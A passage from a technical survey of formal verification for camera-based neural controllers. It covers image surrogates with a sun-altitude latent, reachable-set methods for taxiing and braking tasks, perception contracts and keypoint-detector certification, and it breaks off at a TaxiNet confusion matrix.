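| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN from the original proof | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
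| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The result for colour braking is the most striking, but the comparison was uneven. The world model received the true sun altitude for every frame. The GAN has no such input, and Akinwande and colleagues set its latents to zero, the centre of their range, so its images were not matched to the lighting in each frame.

Scoring a GAN at the centre of its latent range tests only one image per state. This is less of a problem for the braking GANs, because the verified range is so narrow that the central image is probably close to every image the proof covers. If so, the low score is a fair criticism of that proof, though the GANs might reproduce the frames much better with other latents. The central image is much less representative of the wide range in the taxiing proof, which would need a search for the best latents like the one by Ma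 and colleagues.

The choice of measure also favours the world models, because SSIM is part of their training loss, whereas the GANs were trained against a discriminator. The training images may have differed too. Cai and colleagues did not publish theirs, so their GANs may have been trained on images of other places or in other light, or even on the test frames.

The other rows help to separate these effects. Only the colour braking model has a physical latent, so the grey model had no information about the sun, yet it still scored 0.713 against 0.449. For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues retrained the convolutional GAN on the same frames as their own model. In this comparison, the cleanest in the table, the large world model scored 0.904 with a twelfth of the GAN's parameters, and the GAN scored 0.855. The original distilled GAN also scored lower than the world model, although it was distilled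 from a GAN trained on the test frames. Direct training therefore seems to have a real advantage, though a smaller one for taxiing than the colour braking result might suggest.

Even a good score is a weaker guarantee than coverage. An RMSE of 0.118 means that a typical pixel is off by about a tenth of the full range, even with the correct sun altitude. Mao and colleagues warn that images with closely matching pixels can come from very different physical states. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a distant car occupies few pixels, so an error in its size hardly affects the score but may change the estimated distance by several metres.

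### One named condition

The latent in the colour model has a clear meaning, but it represents only the sun's altitude. The model has no input for clouds, rain, fog, a wet road, oncoming headlights or the sun's compass direction, and its altitude range excludes night. It produces a single image for any given distance, speed and sun altitude. Apart from the sun's altitude, it is as deterministic as the decoder of Geng and colleagues, and it averages over any other variation in its training data.

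A physical latent specifies precisely which conditions the proof covers. Anyone can calculate the sun's altitude from the time, date and location, so a driver or a monitoring program can check whether the car is inside the verified range. If the proof fails, the engineer can divide the range to find out whether low sun is the cause. After a successful proof, a tester can photograph the same road with the sun at 5, 20 and 60 degrees and compare the photographs with the generated images.

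Each added condition needs labels. A simulator can supply them automatically, because conditions such as rain are set before it draws the image. On a real road, the density of fog or the depth of water on the tarmac is harder to measure. Rough labels like those Mao and colleagues use might help. For example, fog could be recorded as visibility between 200 and 400 metres, though none of these studies has tried this for weather. Each added condition also multiplies the verifier's work, as an extra state quantity does.

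Some variation may never fit into a list of named quantities. The height of the sun is one number, but the shape of a shadow or the pattern of graffiti on a wall would need many. A generator could combine physical latents for the conditions engineers can name with unnamed latents for the rest. Readers could then tell which part of the proof has a stated meaning, but the question of what range to cover would remain for the unnamed latents.

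### Light that changes during a run

A range for the sun's altitude doesn't specify how it may change from one image to the next. Akinwande and colleagues kept the altitude fixed during each drive in the training data, but their proof allows any altitude at every step, so the modelled sun may be at the horizon in one image and overhead a twentieth of a second later. Cai and colleagues also let their latents take new values at each step.

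As with the dashes on the runway, this can't make a proof wrong. A fixed altitude of 20 degrees is one of the sequences the proof covers, and so is every gradual change within the range. But the proof also has to cover impossible sequences, and some of these may be dangerous even when the real ones are not.

For example, a car is 22 metres from an obstacle and travels at 15 metres per second. With a low sun, the controller brakes at 4 m/s² over the first 11 metres and at 7 m/s² over the last 11. With a high sun, it brakes at 7 m/s² first and then at 4 m/s². Braking at a rate a over a distance x reduces the square of the speed by 2ax, and the car needs a total reduction of 15² = 225 m²/s² to stop.

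With a low sun, the car brakes at 4 m/s² over the first 11 metres and at 7 m/s² over the next 11. This is enough to reduce its squared speed by 2 × 4 × 11 + 2 × 7 × 11 = 242, more than the initial 225, so the car stops with more than a metre to spare. With a high sun, the two braking rates swap and the car stops again. If the sun's altitude may change at every step, the sun can be low during the first half and high during the second. The car then brakes at 4 m/s² all the way, its squared speed falls by only 176, and it hits the obstacle at √(225 − 176) = 7 m/s. The proof fails because of this crash, even though the real sun could not move that far in the less than one second the car takes to cover the first half.

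The same calculation shows the danger of assuming that the light stays constant. Suppose the latent is the brightness of the road rather than the sun's altitude, and a dark and a bright road affect the controller as the low and high sun did. A verifier that holds each brightness constant throughout the approach finds that the car always stops. But a bridge may shade the first 11 metres and leave the rest in sunlight. The real car then brakes weakly in both halves and crashes, in a sequence the proof doesn't cover. Whether a latent can be held constant depends on what it represents, so we can't decide this for an unnamed latent.

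Many conditions lie between these extremes. The sun's altitude changes by at most 15 degrees per hour, or about 0.05 degrees in the 12 seconds that the braking proof covers. A cloud may take a few seconds to cover the sun. To represent such a change, a verifier can treat the latent as an additional state quantity with its own equation:

next z = z + w, with w between −r and r

Here r is the largest possible change in one step. If r = 0, the latent stays fixed, and if r is as large as the full range, the latent can take any value at every step. Geng and colleagues use the fixed version for two other quantities in a four-dimensional braking problem, the strength of the brakes and the deceleration without braking. Both are part of the state and stay constant during a run. Neither is visible in the image, so they affect later frames only by changing the distance. The same construction would work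 for the light if the light were also an input to the decoder.

Adding a quantity such as sun altitude to the state doesn't automatically make the proof tighter. A box stores a range of speeds and a range of sun altitudes, but not which altitude led to which speed. At the next step, the verifier has to combine every speed with every altitude, so it again includes impossible sequences. To exclude them, it must also divide the range of altitudes, which multiplies the number of cells.

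For a quantity that changes as slowly as the sun's altitude, the engineer can use a method that takes less computation: divide the range from 0 to 90 degrees into nine bands of 10 degrees, prove each band separately, and let the altitude change freely within its band. The sun then cannot jump from the horizon to overhead. Extending each band by 0.05 degrees at the upper end also covers runs in which the sun crosses a border. The verifier must complete nine proofs, but each should be easier because the largest McCormick gap also shrinks to about a ninth of its size.

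Brightness would still need to change freely as the car passes under trees or bridges, so a model could treat brightness and the sun's position differently. Before building such a model, an engineer could check whether impossible sequences matter by replaying failed runs with the sun held still. If the car still crashes, the failure doesn't depend on the sun jumping from one position to another.

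## Computing reachable sets through an image model

Replacing the camera with a surrogate turns the closed loop into a chain of formulas that a verifier can bound. The verifier must follow each cell of starting states through that chain until the vehicle is safe. On the emergency-braking problem, this can take up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds of driving, over which any excess in the bounds can compound.

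### One-step and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues divide the excess into two kinds. *One-step error* arises within a single control period, largely because the verifier loses the link between state and action. In the earlier braking example, speeds ran from 15 to 15.3 metres per second and commands from 0.4 to 0.7, so the next speed lay between 14.68 and 15.07. The lower limit is for a car that starts slowest and brakes hardest. Suppose the controller's braking command actually rises steadily with speed, from 0.4 at 15 metres per second to 0.7 at 15.3. The next speed then lies between 14.77 and 14.98, a spread of 0.22 instead of 0.38. A verifier that computes the range of commands before applying the equations of motion loses this relationship and so produces the wider range.

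*Multi-step error* arises between control periods. Katz and colleagues computed which cells the aircraft may enter next from each cell. The set of next states rarely fits the grid exactly, so the verifier counts a whole cell as reachable even if the set extends only one millimetre into it. The next step then starts from all the states in the cells counted as reachable.

### Composition and unrolling

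Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by composing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into a single network that takes the state and latents and returns the next state. Bounds on this network preserve the link between state and action.

The braking car's equations of motion are linear, so they become one more layer of the network. The taxiing equations contain a tangent. The first rough bounds from α,β-CROWN included steering angles past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite, and the analysis failed. Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, which computes the exact output set of a ReLU network as a collection of pieces, each linear in the inputs. They then replaced the equations of motion with linear ones plus a bound on the error. This gives tight sets, but only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

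*Unrolling* reduces multi-step error. It chains several copies of the composed network, one for each control period, and rounds to the grid only after the last copy. Each copy has its own latents, so the chained network has more inputs as well as more layers. The verifier must also compute the reachable sets for the intermediate periods, because a vehicle could enter a forbidden state during one of them.

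On the taxiing problem, both changes reduced the number of cells computed as reachable. From a single starting cell, the older method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps, composition gave 40, and composition with two unrolled steps gave 25. When the aircraft could start anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the final set around the centreline contained 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively.

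The last improvement, from one step to two, made the final set 37 per cent smaller but raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955. The aircraft could already be proved safe without it, so the extra precision matters only in harder cases, of which Cai and colleagues constructed two. In the first, with cells twice as wide in both directions, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. In the second, with a less thoroughly trained controller, the older method failed and both new ones succeeded.

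### Why a slower controller was easier to verify

On the braking problem, the one-step method verified no cells, not even the one with the slowest cars furthest from the obstacle. That cell covers distances from 59.4 to 60 metres and speeds up to 0.3 metres per second. In one step of 0.05 seconds, the fastest car in it moves 1.5 centimetres, which is enough to touch the next cell, and rounding then adds the whole of the next cell to the reachable set.

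The speed range doesn't shrink either. A car at 0.3 metres per second stops within one step only if it brakes at 6 m/s² or more. With gentler braking, some next states remain in the lowest row of cells, and rounding restores the full range from 0 to 0.3. The modelled car therefore never slows down, advances a whole 60-centimetre cell at every step, and eventually hits the obstacle.

Unrolling gives the car time to leave its row before the next rounding. A deceleration of 3 m/s² is enough to stop the car over two steps, and 2 m/s² is enough over three. Even without braking, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s². This is why the number of verified cells rose from 0 to 384 and then to 2,669. Simulation had falsified another 3,463 cells.

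Another way to round less often is to let the controller decide less often. Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with controllers that act 10 and 5 times a second instead of 20. Arranged by the time between two roundings, their results form a clear pattern:

| Time between roundings | Controller and unrolled steps | Verified cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, one step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, two steps | 384 |
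| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, one step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, three steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, two steps | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, one step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, three steps | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, two steps | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, three steps | 6,035 |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz, but the main text shows which order is correct.) The number of cells depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Two quite different set-ups with the same interval have counts only a few dozen cells apart.

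The slower controllers were easier to verify but slightly less safe. Simulation falsified 58 more cells at 10 Hz than at 20 Hz, and 154 more at 5 Hz. Choosing the frequency with the largest verified region would therefore make the car slightly less safe.

### Verification in continuous time

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* found the same effect on the taxiing problem, where the share of verified cells fell from 90 per cent at 1 Hz to 89 at 2 Hz, 76 at 10 Hz and zero at 100 Hz. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues responded by treating the controller as if it adjusted the steering continuously, with no control period.

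For each cell, the researchers fit a linear formula that gives the steering angle from the position and heading, and add an error band around it. A standard tool for differential equations then computes the states the aircraft can reach over a period of time as the steering changes continuously. The method rounds to the grid only at the end of that period, so the rounding interval no longer depends on how often the controller acts. The formula has to hold wherever the aircraft may go during the period, so they estimate that region from simulations, enlarge it, and check that the computed set stays inside.

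This method verified 84 per cent of the cells, but the result isn't yet a proof, because a proof requires the network's output to stay inside the error band throughout each region. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80 per cent of cells, and some α,β-CROWN runs timed out after 12 hours. Most of the completed checks succeeded, but a few found outputs about 5 per cent beyond the band. Widening the bands by a further 10 per cent reduced the verified share to 83 per cent. The fixed-frequency percentages use the same bands, so they aren't yet proven either.

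The failed checks compare the network's output with a formula that depends on its inputs, whereas most verification tools are built to check limits on the output alone. Researchers can work around this by passing the inputs through to the last layer.

### A procedure that resolved every grey-scale cell

Akinwande and colleagues kept the 20 Hz controller and changed the analysis. They follow each starting cell separately and pass the computed box on to the next step without rounding it to the grid. The modelled car now slows down properly, because its upper speed limit falls by at least 0.13 metres per second at each step. The procedure combines five analyses:

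1. *Falsification* simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents in each cell, followed by a more targeted search. It repeats any crash in higher precision before counting it.
2. *Forward analysis* bounds the images, the command and the next state, step by step. It verifies the cell once the upper speed limit reaches zero, and gives up if the lower distance limit gets there first. To tighten the bounds, it also tunes the slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU.
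3. *Adaptive refinement* splits a difficult cell into 4, 16 or 36 smaller ones, all of which must pass. Three stubborn cells needed 144 pieces.
4. *Symbolic analysis* bounds several steps at once, as unrolling does, to keep the links between them.
5. *Backward analysis* starts from the crash and works out from which earlier states it is still possible.

Backward analysis saves forward steps. For the cell with distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 15 to 15.3 metres per second, forward analysis alone needs 66 steps to show that the car stops, assuming the command never falls below 0.4. But after 35 steps, the speed is at most 7.1 metres per second and the distance at least 10.2 metres. From there the car would stop within 10.2 metres even if it never braked again. The forward box is then outside the set of states that can still lead to a crash, so the verifier can skip the remaining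 31 steps and their images.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) sets out the general rule for controllers that read the state directly. The verifier computes some steps forward from the starting states and the rest backward from the forbidden states. If the two sets do not overlap, the system is safe. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier instead needs a backward set containing only states that are certain to reach it, and the forward set must lie inside that set. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) developed algorithms for both kinds of backward set when the equations of motion are nonlinear.

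Cai and colleagues also searched backwards, but through a list of moves from cell to cell. They began with the unsafe cells, added every cell that could lead to one, and declared the rest safe. Since the moves already included the rounding, the search could not remove it. Composition can also support backward analysis without a grid. For controllers that do not use a camera, *BernBRS* (2026) merges the controller and linear equations of motion exactly into one network, with extra neurons that carry the state along, and computes backward sets from that network.

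Akinwande and colleagues applied their procedure to the grey-scale GAN of Cai and colleagues and to their own colour world model:

| Outcome | Grey-scale GAN | Colour world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by slope tuning and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
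| Total verified | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues had not finished the colour run and still had to analyse 1,822 of its 1,825 unresolved cells. On the grey-scale problem, more than 80 per cent of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the rest took about 880. If the colour problem follows the same pattern, they expect it to need about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, but the remaining cells could be harder than expected.

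Cai and colleagues report 374 hours for their three-step analysis. This seems to be much less computation, but they did not specify the hardware, and their appendix links the figure to the 10 Hz controller. Akinwande and colleagues also spent nearly all their time on cells that the earlier method had not verified. The 2,669 cells it had verified took them less than 10 GPU-hours.

Symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, and Akinwande and colleagues have not found out why. This is surprising because Cai and colleagues could not verify any braking cells at 20 Hz without unrolling. Unrolling may have helped them mainly by removing the rounding to the grid, which the new procedure avoids from the start.

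Rounding errors are a small concern for these verdicts, as they are for others. Akinwande and colleagues check for them by comparing calculations in lower and higher precision, which would catch many errors but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

### How many cells depend on the camera?

Many braking cells have the same outcome whatever the controller sees. With the constants of the released model, the car stops in time from about 3,775 of the 10,000 cells even if it never brakes. About 3,300 others contain starting states from which even full braking cannot stop the car in time. What the controller sees can affect the outcome only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

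In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) attempted the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. They first checked whether the car would stop with no braking at all, which took microseconds per cell and settled 1,105 cells. Bounding the network, both one step at a time and over several steps, settled only 11 more. The whole attempt took 120 GPU-hours and left 2,752 cells unresolved.

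These 1,105 cells and the 2,669 from the three-step method total 3,774, the number that backward analysis later verified on the same surrogate. This is also almost exactly the number of cells in which the car does not need to brake. The three-step method had therefore very probably verified only such cells at 20 Hz, and its proofs did not depend on the images.

This makes the later grey-scale result more impressive than it looks from the totals. Forward analysis, refinement and symbolic analysis together verified 2,762 cells in which the car has to brake, where the three-step method had apparently verified none. The colour result looks weaker by the same measure, because without the 3,774 easy cells, the procedure verified 903 cells and left 1,825 open. It resolved over 80 per cent of the whole grid, but of the cells that need braking and that simulation had not falsified, it proved only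 about a third safe.

### How much of the excess comes from vision?

Geng and colleagues measured which part of the loop makes the computed sets too large. They compared the vision part, meaning the surrogate and controller together, with the equations of motion. For each box of starting states, they computed three sequences of sets over 20 steps:

- The *true* sets come from 4,096 simulated runs. At each step, the box around the simulated states stands in for the exact reachable set.
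- The *dynamics-only* sets use the lowest and highest action found on a dense grid of states, so that only the equations of motion add excess.
- The *full* sets use the verifier's bounds for both parts.

If W is the average width of the sets, the share of the excess that comes from vision is

η = (W full − W dynamics-only) / (W full − W true)

For example, if the widths are 3, 1.5 and 1, the total excess is 2. Vision accounts for 1.5 of it, or 75 per cent.

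Across the four control tasks, the average share ranged from 67 per cent for the cart and pole to 78 per cent for braking. It grew with the size of the starting box, from 36 to 62 per cent for boxes 1 per cent as wide as the full range of starting states to 83 to 96 per cent for boxes 10 per cent as wide. Linear bounds on the networks are almost exact in a small box, where the images barely change, and become loose as the box grows and many pixels vary.

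The measurement can't separate the surrogate's error from the controller's, because the verifier bounds them as one network. An engineer therefore can't use it to decide which of the two to simplify first. It doesn't fully separate vision from dynamics either. The dynamics-only sets still combine every state in a box with every action, which loses the link between state and action, and the resulting error counts toward the dynamics. Vision's share of the error also depends on the bounding method, and a tighter method would probably reduce it. The true and dynamics-only sets come from samples, so they may be slightly too small. The surrogate also had no latents, which would have given the verifier more to bound in the vision part.

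The vision part of a camera-based system plausibly causes much of the looseness in its reachable sets, but this doesn't extend to neural controllers in general. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) found that the equations of motion caused most of the looseness on a standard set of problems whose controllers read the state directly. In one case, a robot with a controller of 500 neurons, only seven neurons were unstable on the first pass. Such a network is easy to bound, but the robot's motion is harder because it includes products of speed with the sine and cosine of its heading.

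### Tighter bounds or smaller boxes

A verifier can spend its time on tighter bounds for each box or on a larger number of small boxes. Geng and colleagues compared four bounding methods on the same ten boxes per task, without splitting any of them. The table gives the average width of the interval that the verifier computes for the safety margin, and the average time per box:

| Method | Braking: width | Braking: seconds | Cart and pole: width | Cart and pole: seconds |
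|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1.960 | 0.13 | 0.695 | 0.07 |
| Linear bounds, mostly forward | 0.624 | 1.85 | 0.013 | 0.81 |
| Linear bounds, fully backward | 0.231 | 97.69 | 0.010 | 52.87 |
| Star sets | 0.205 | 149.29 | 0.010 | 893.65 |

The fully backward method, CROWN, traces the bounds for each neuron back to the input, which is slow when a layer contains a whole image. The mostly forward method carries linear formulas from layer to layer, which avoids tracing bounds back for every pixel. Star sets describe the possible values as a shape with many linear constraints. They are similar to the sets that nnenum computes, but are approximate here.

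Geng and colleagues chose the mostly forward method, which can analyse about 50 smaller boxes in the time CROWN needs for one braking box. They did not run the two slower methods under the same total time limit, so the comparison doesn't prove that this choice is best. It does rule out plain intervals, the fastest option. On a version of the cart-and-pole task in which all four state quantities vary, the interval method analysed more than 130,000 boxes in 800 seconds without reaching a verdict on any.

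With four quantities, it also matters where the verifier cuts, because halving every side of a box produces 16 pieces, most of which may be no easier to analyse. Geng and colleagues therefore distinguish two reasons why a box may remain unknown. A *mixed* box contains both safe and unsafe starts, so no bound can prove the whole box safe or unsafe. A *loose* box contains only one kind, but its bounds are too wide to show this.

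To tell mixed boxes from loose ones, the method simulates 1,000 runs and fits a statistical model that predicts the safety margin of any start. If the predicted margin changes sign within an unknown box, the method treats the box as mixed and cuts it across the predicted border. It treats any other unknown box as loose and applies *action-guided splitting*, which halves the box along each quantity in turn, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two sequences of commands. It then cuts the box along the quantity with the largest total.

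The cart's speed shows why whole runs matter. A single image doesn't reveal the speed, so it has no effect on the first command. It also hardly affects whether the pole stays upright, but it moves the cart and so changes the later images. A rule based only on how the current command changes, which Wang, Pei and colleagues had used for single networks, never split the starting set by cart speed and left 86 per cent of the set unknown. A rule based only on the predicted margin rarely split it by speed and left 63 per cent unknown.

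Action-guided splitting made 34 per cent of its cuts along the cart's speed. Within 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, it reduced the unknown share to 8.18 per cent, while halving every quantity left 21.88 per cent unknown. On the four-quantity braking problem, it left 55.55 per cent unknown, compared with 80.55 per cent for halving every quantity. With only two quantities, it did about as well as the best simpler rule.

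The method uses the simulations and the statistical model only to choose where to cut and which box to analyse next. Every verdict comes from bounds that hold for the whole box, so a poor prediction can slow the analysis but can't produce a false proof.

### The controller also has to be verifiable

A compact surrogate doesn't help much if the perception head that receives its images is hard to bound. Akinwande and colleagues tested three perception heads with the same colour world model. Each started on the same block of 100 difficult cells, with distances from 10.8 to 16.8 metres and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 metres per second, and had about 10 GPU-hours:

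| Perception head | Parameters | Verified cells | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Released size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The convolutional head finished the block and continued with other cells. The small attention head is nearly the same size and about as accurate, but it took more than twice as long per cell, so attention itself makes verification harder. The large head estimated distances more than twice as accurately as the others, but each of its cells took almost an hour. The times are approximate because up to three processes shared the graphics processor, but sharing cannot explain such a large gap.

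Networks with attention can be verified, but doing so takes a lot of computing. Cai and colleagues had earlier analysed a colour version with attention in both the generator and the controller, at 10 Hz. They verified 5,707 cells and left 776 unresolved after 3,609 hours of computing, about ten times as long as the grey-scale version took. This generator later proved too large for Akinwande and colleagues' procedure at 20 Hz.

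These results complicate the design of the car, because a head with an error of 17 centimetres is better for driving but one with an error of 38 centimetres is much easier to verify. Falsification can be applied to either head, so a developer who chooses the more accurate one still gets a list of failures, but far fewer proofs in the same time.

A controller that reads the state directly takes less computation to verify if its inputs are rounded. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) builds on the observation that coarse rounding often reduces a controller's performance only slightly. All the states in one box round to the same input and lead to exactly the same action, so the verifier can run the network once per box instead of bounding its output. A camera-based car could round its distance estimate before passing it to the braking policy. This would make the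 policy easy to analyse, but the verifier would still need to know which estimates the perception head can produce from the images.

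## Bounding the perception error instead of the image

An image can affect the braking car only through the distance estimate, so a verifier can leave out the camera and use a bound on the perception head's error.

In the toy example with the ten-pixel camera, the shadow always adds one metre to the estimated distance. Knowing this is enough to reach the right verdict for both thresholds without considering each of the ten shadow positions separately.

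### Perception contracts

Such a bound is called a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map that assigns to each state s a set M(s), which here contains estimates instead of images. The map must meet two conditions:

- *Conformance:* for every state in a stated region and every environment in a stated range, the perception head's estimate lies in M(s).
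- *Correctness:* the closed loop meets its safety requirement even if the estimate may be any value in M(s).

If both hold, the real loop is safe, provided that the stated region contains every state the vehicle can reach. Li and colleagues argue that a very crude region is enough to start with, so we don't need to know the reachable states before doing the proof. If the sets computed from the contract never leave that region, the step-by-step argument used earlier for images applies here too.

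An engineer can check correctness and conformance separately. Correctness involves the vehicle's motion but no images, so the engineer can use tools made for controllers that read a few numbers. Conformance can be checked one image at a time because it doesn't involve motion. After replacing the perception head, the engineer has to repeat only the conformance check, as long as the new head meets the old contract.

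The bound depends on the state because perception errors vary with the state. A perception head might misjudge the distance to a car by 3 metres when the car is 50 metres away, and by 30 centimetres when it is 5 metres away. A single limit of 3 metres would cover both errors, but would make it very hard to prove that the controlled car can stop close to an obstacle.

The taxiing problem shows how a contract leads to a safety result. Suppose the position estimate is always within 1 metre of the truth and the heading estimate within 2 degrees. The steering law multiplies these errors by 0.74 and 0.44, so with all angles in degrees the steering command is off by at most

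0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62 degrees

If both errors stay at their limits with the same sign, the aircraft settles on a straight path where the steering command is zero. On that path, 0.74 × (p + 1) + 0.44 × 2 = 0, so p is about −2.2 metres. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, a linear approximation of its motion gives almost the same maximum distance from the centreline for errors that change from one image to the next. The runway extends 10 metres to each side, so this contract leaves a wide margin.

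### Deriving the bound from the safety requirement

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, begin with the safety requirement and work out how much error it allows. They divide the states into cells and build a set of permitted estimates for each:

1. Linear regression on recorded pairs of true and estimated values gives the centre of the set. This accounts for a steady bias, such as a network that usually reports 0.9 metres when the car is 1 metre from the middle of the lane.
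2. An optimiser finds the estimate nearest to this centre that would make the next state violate the requirement. The radius of the set is just below that distance. If an estimate under 0.4 metres would be dangerous in the example, the radius is just under 0.5.

The resulting model of perception is safe by construction, but the real network may not always stay inside the permitted sets. Hsieh and colleagues use test images to measure how often it does.

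The first case is a simulated electric car that finds its lane with LaneNet, a network that reads colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the middle of the lane and must not stray more than 2 metres from it. The training data contain at least 300 images per cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The proof must show that a *tracking error*, which combines the position and heading errors, never increases from one step to the next. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, confirmed this for the controller code with the permitted sets in place of the network.

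The share of the real network's estimates that fell inside the permitted set varied greatly. In the finest of three grids, with 8 by 20 cells, it was above 90 per cent in several cells but very low in a band through the centre. When the car is already in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, almost any misjudgement increases the tracking error, so the permitted radius shrinks to nearly zero. A second case, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, showed the same pattern.

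Hsieh and colleagues consider these failures near the centre unimportant, since the car is safest there. That is plausible, but the proof still has a gap because the argument that the error never increases does not hold in those cells. A weaker requirement that lets the error grow as long as it stays below a small limit would be more suitable.

### Learning the bound from data

Li and colleagues reverse the order, first fitting a contract to the perception system's measured errors and then checking whether it is tight enough for safety. Regression again gives the centre of each set, but they choose the radius so that the sets contain a required share of the samples. A statistical bound like the one Ma and colleagues used for starting states limits how far the true share may fall below the share in the samples. For a margin of 1 percentage point and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, it requires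 about 34,500 independent samples. Strictly, these samples must not be the ones used to fit the contract. The published algorithm uses the same samples to fit the contract and compute the bound, but with so many samples the difference is probably small.

A reachability tool then computes where the vehicle can go under this contract. If the reachable set lies inside the safe region, the search ends with a proof. If at some moment the set lies completely outside the safe region, the algorithm reports a counterexample. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes the environmental conditions with the largest errors, and fits a new contract. The output therefore includes a range of conditions under which the contract is tight enough. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier lane-keeping contracts, including those by Astorga and co-authors, which fixed the range in advance.

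The algorithm was tested on a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2,300 metres away at 10 metres per second. A network marks known points of the runway in each image, and a geometric formula is used to calculate the aircraft's position and direction from those points. The two environmental quantities are the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm produced a tight enough contract. It had removed most conditions with very weak or very strong ambient light, and some with nearly normal ambient light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, where glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles but in dimmer ambient light, perception worked well because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who tested ambient light and sun angle separately could easily miss this interaction.

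Simulations largely agreed with the analysis. All 30 runs under the accepted conditions stayed in the safe region, while 8 of the 10 runs under the removed conditions left it. But one of those 30 runs left the reachable set that was supposed to contain it.

This could happen because the contract was designed to hold for only 90 per cent of estimates. It held for 92.4 per cent of the samples used to build it, and for 29,590 of the roughly 30,000 estimates in the 30 runs. The other 410 violated it, about 14 per run. The theorem assumes that every estimate meets the contract, so strictly the proof does not apply to the real perception system.

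In a second case, which involved a drone flying through gates, the required share was only 70 per cent. The estimate in this case also depends on earlier images, because the software tracks the drone's position over time. A contract that depends only on the current state fits such a system poorly, so Li and colleagues collected their samples along the planned flight path.

### Certifying a keypoint detector

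Samples can't establish that a contract always holds, but a network verifier can do so for a defined set of images. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify a detector that marks 23 keypoints on an aircraft parked at an airport. For each keypoint, the network produces a grid of scores called a heatmap, and the detector places the keypoint where the score is highest. A separate calculation then uses the keypoints to find the aircraft's position and direction relative to the camera.

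Luo and Liu start with the allowed error in the final estimate and use a linear approximation to convert it into joint limits on all 23 keypoints. In the runway example, the distance estimate depended on the gap between the two edges. If both edges shift three pixels to the right, the gap stays the same. A separate limit of one pixel on each edge would rule out this harmless shift, but a joint limit of two pixels on the change in the gap would allow it.

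The verifier computes an over-approximation of all possible heatmaps. A mixed-integer linear programming solver, which handles yes-or-no choices as well as continuous quantities, then searches it for a set of heatmaps whose highest scores break the joint limits. If the solver finds none, the detector is certified for that set of images. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never produce those heatmaps.

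Each set of images consists of a photograph, up to four copies with a person or vehicle pasted in, and all blends between them. The table shows the share of sets that passed when one object was pasted beside the aircraft. The full error limit is 10 degrees for each rotation, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. A set passed "testing" if 100 random blends stayed within the limits.

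| Share of the full error limit | Testing | Joint limits | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

Joint limits clearly help, but precision clearly drops when the requirement is strict. Objects that cover part of the aircraft are harder still to handle. With four such objects, the method certified 51.6 per cent of the sets at the full limit, although all the sets passed testing.

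These certificates fall far short of a contract, because each covers only images close to one photograph, whereas conformance requires covering every image that the camera could deliver in a given state. The blends also don't match what a camera would see as a person moves. An equal blend of a picture with a person on the left and one with a person on the right shows two half-transparent people, and no blend shows a person at the positions in between. The brightness tests changed pixels by at most 2 levels out of 255, far less than a passing cloud would.

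### From a confusion matrix to a probability

If perception errors are too large for any useful contract to hold all the time, an engineer can estimate how likely they are to cause an accident. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input.

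They sort positions into five ranges and headings into three, then run the network on 11,108 labelled images. A *confusion matrix* counts how often it reports each range for each true one. For headings, it looks like this:

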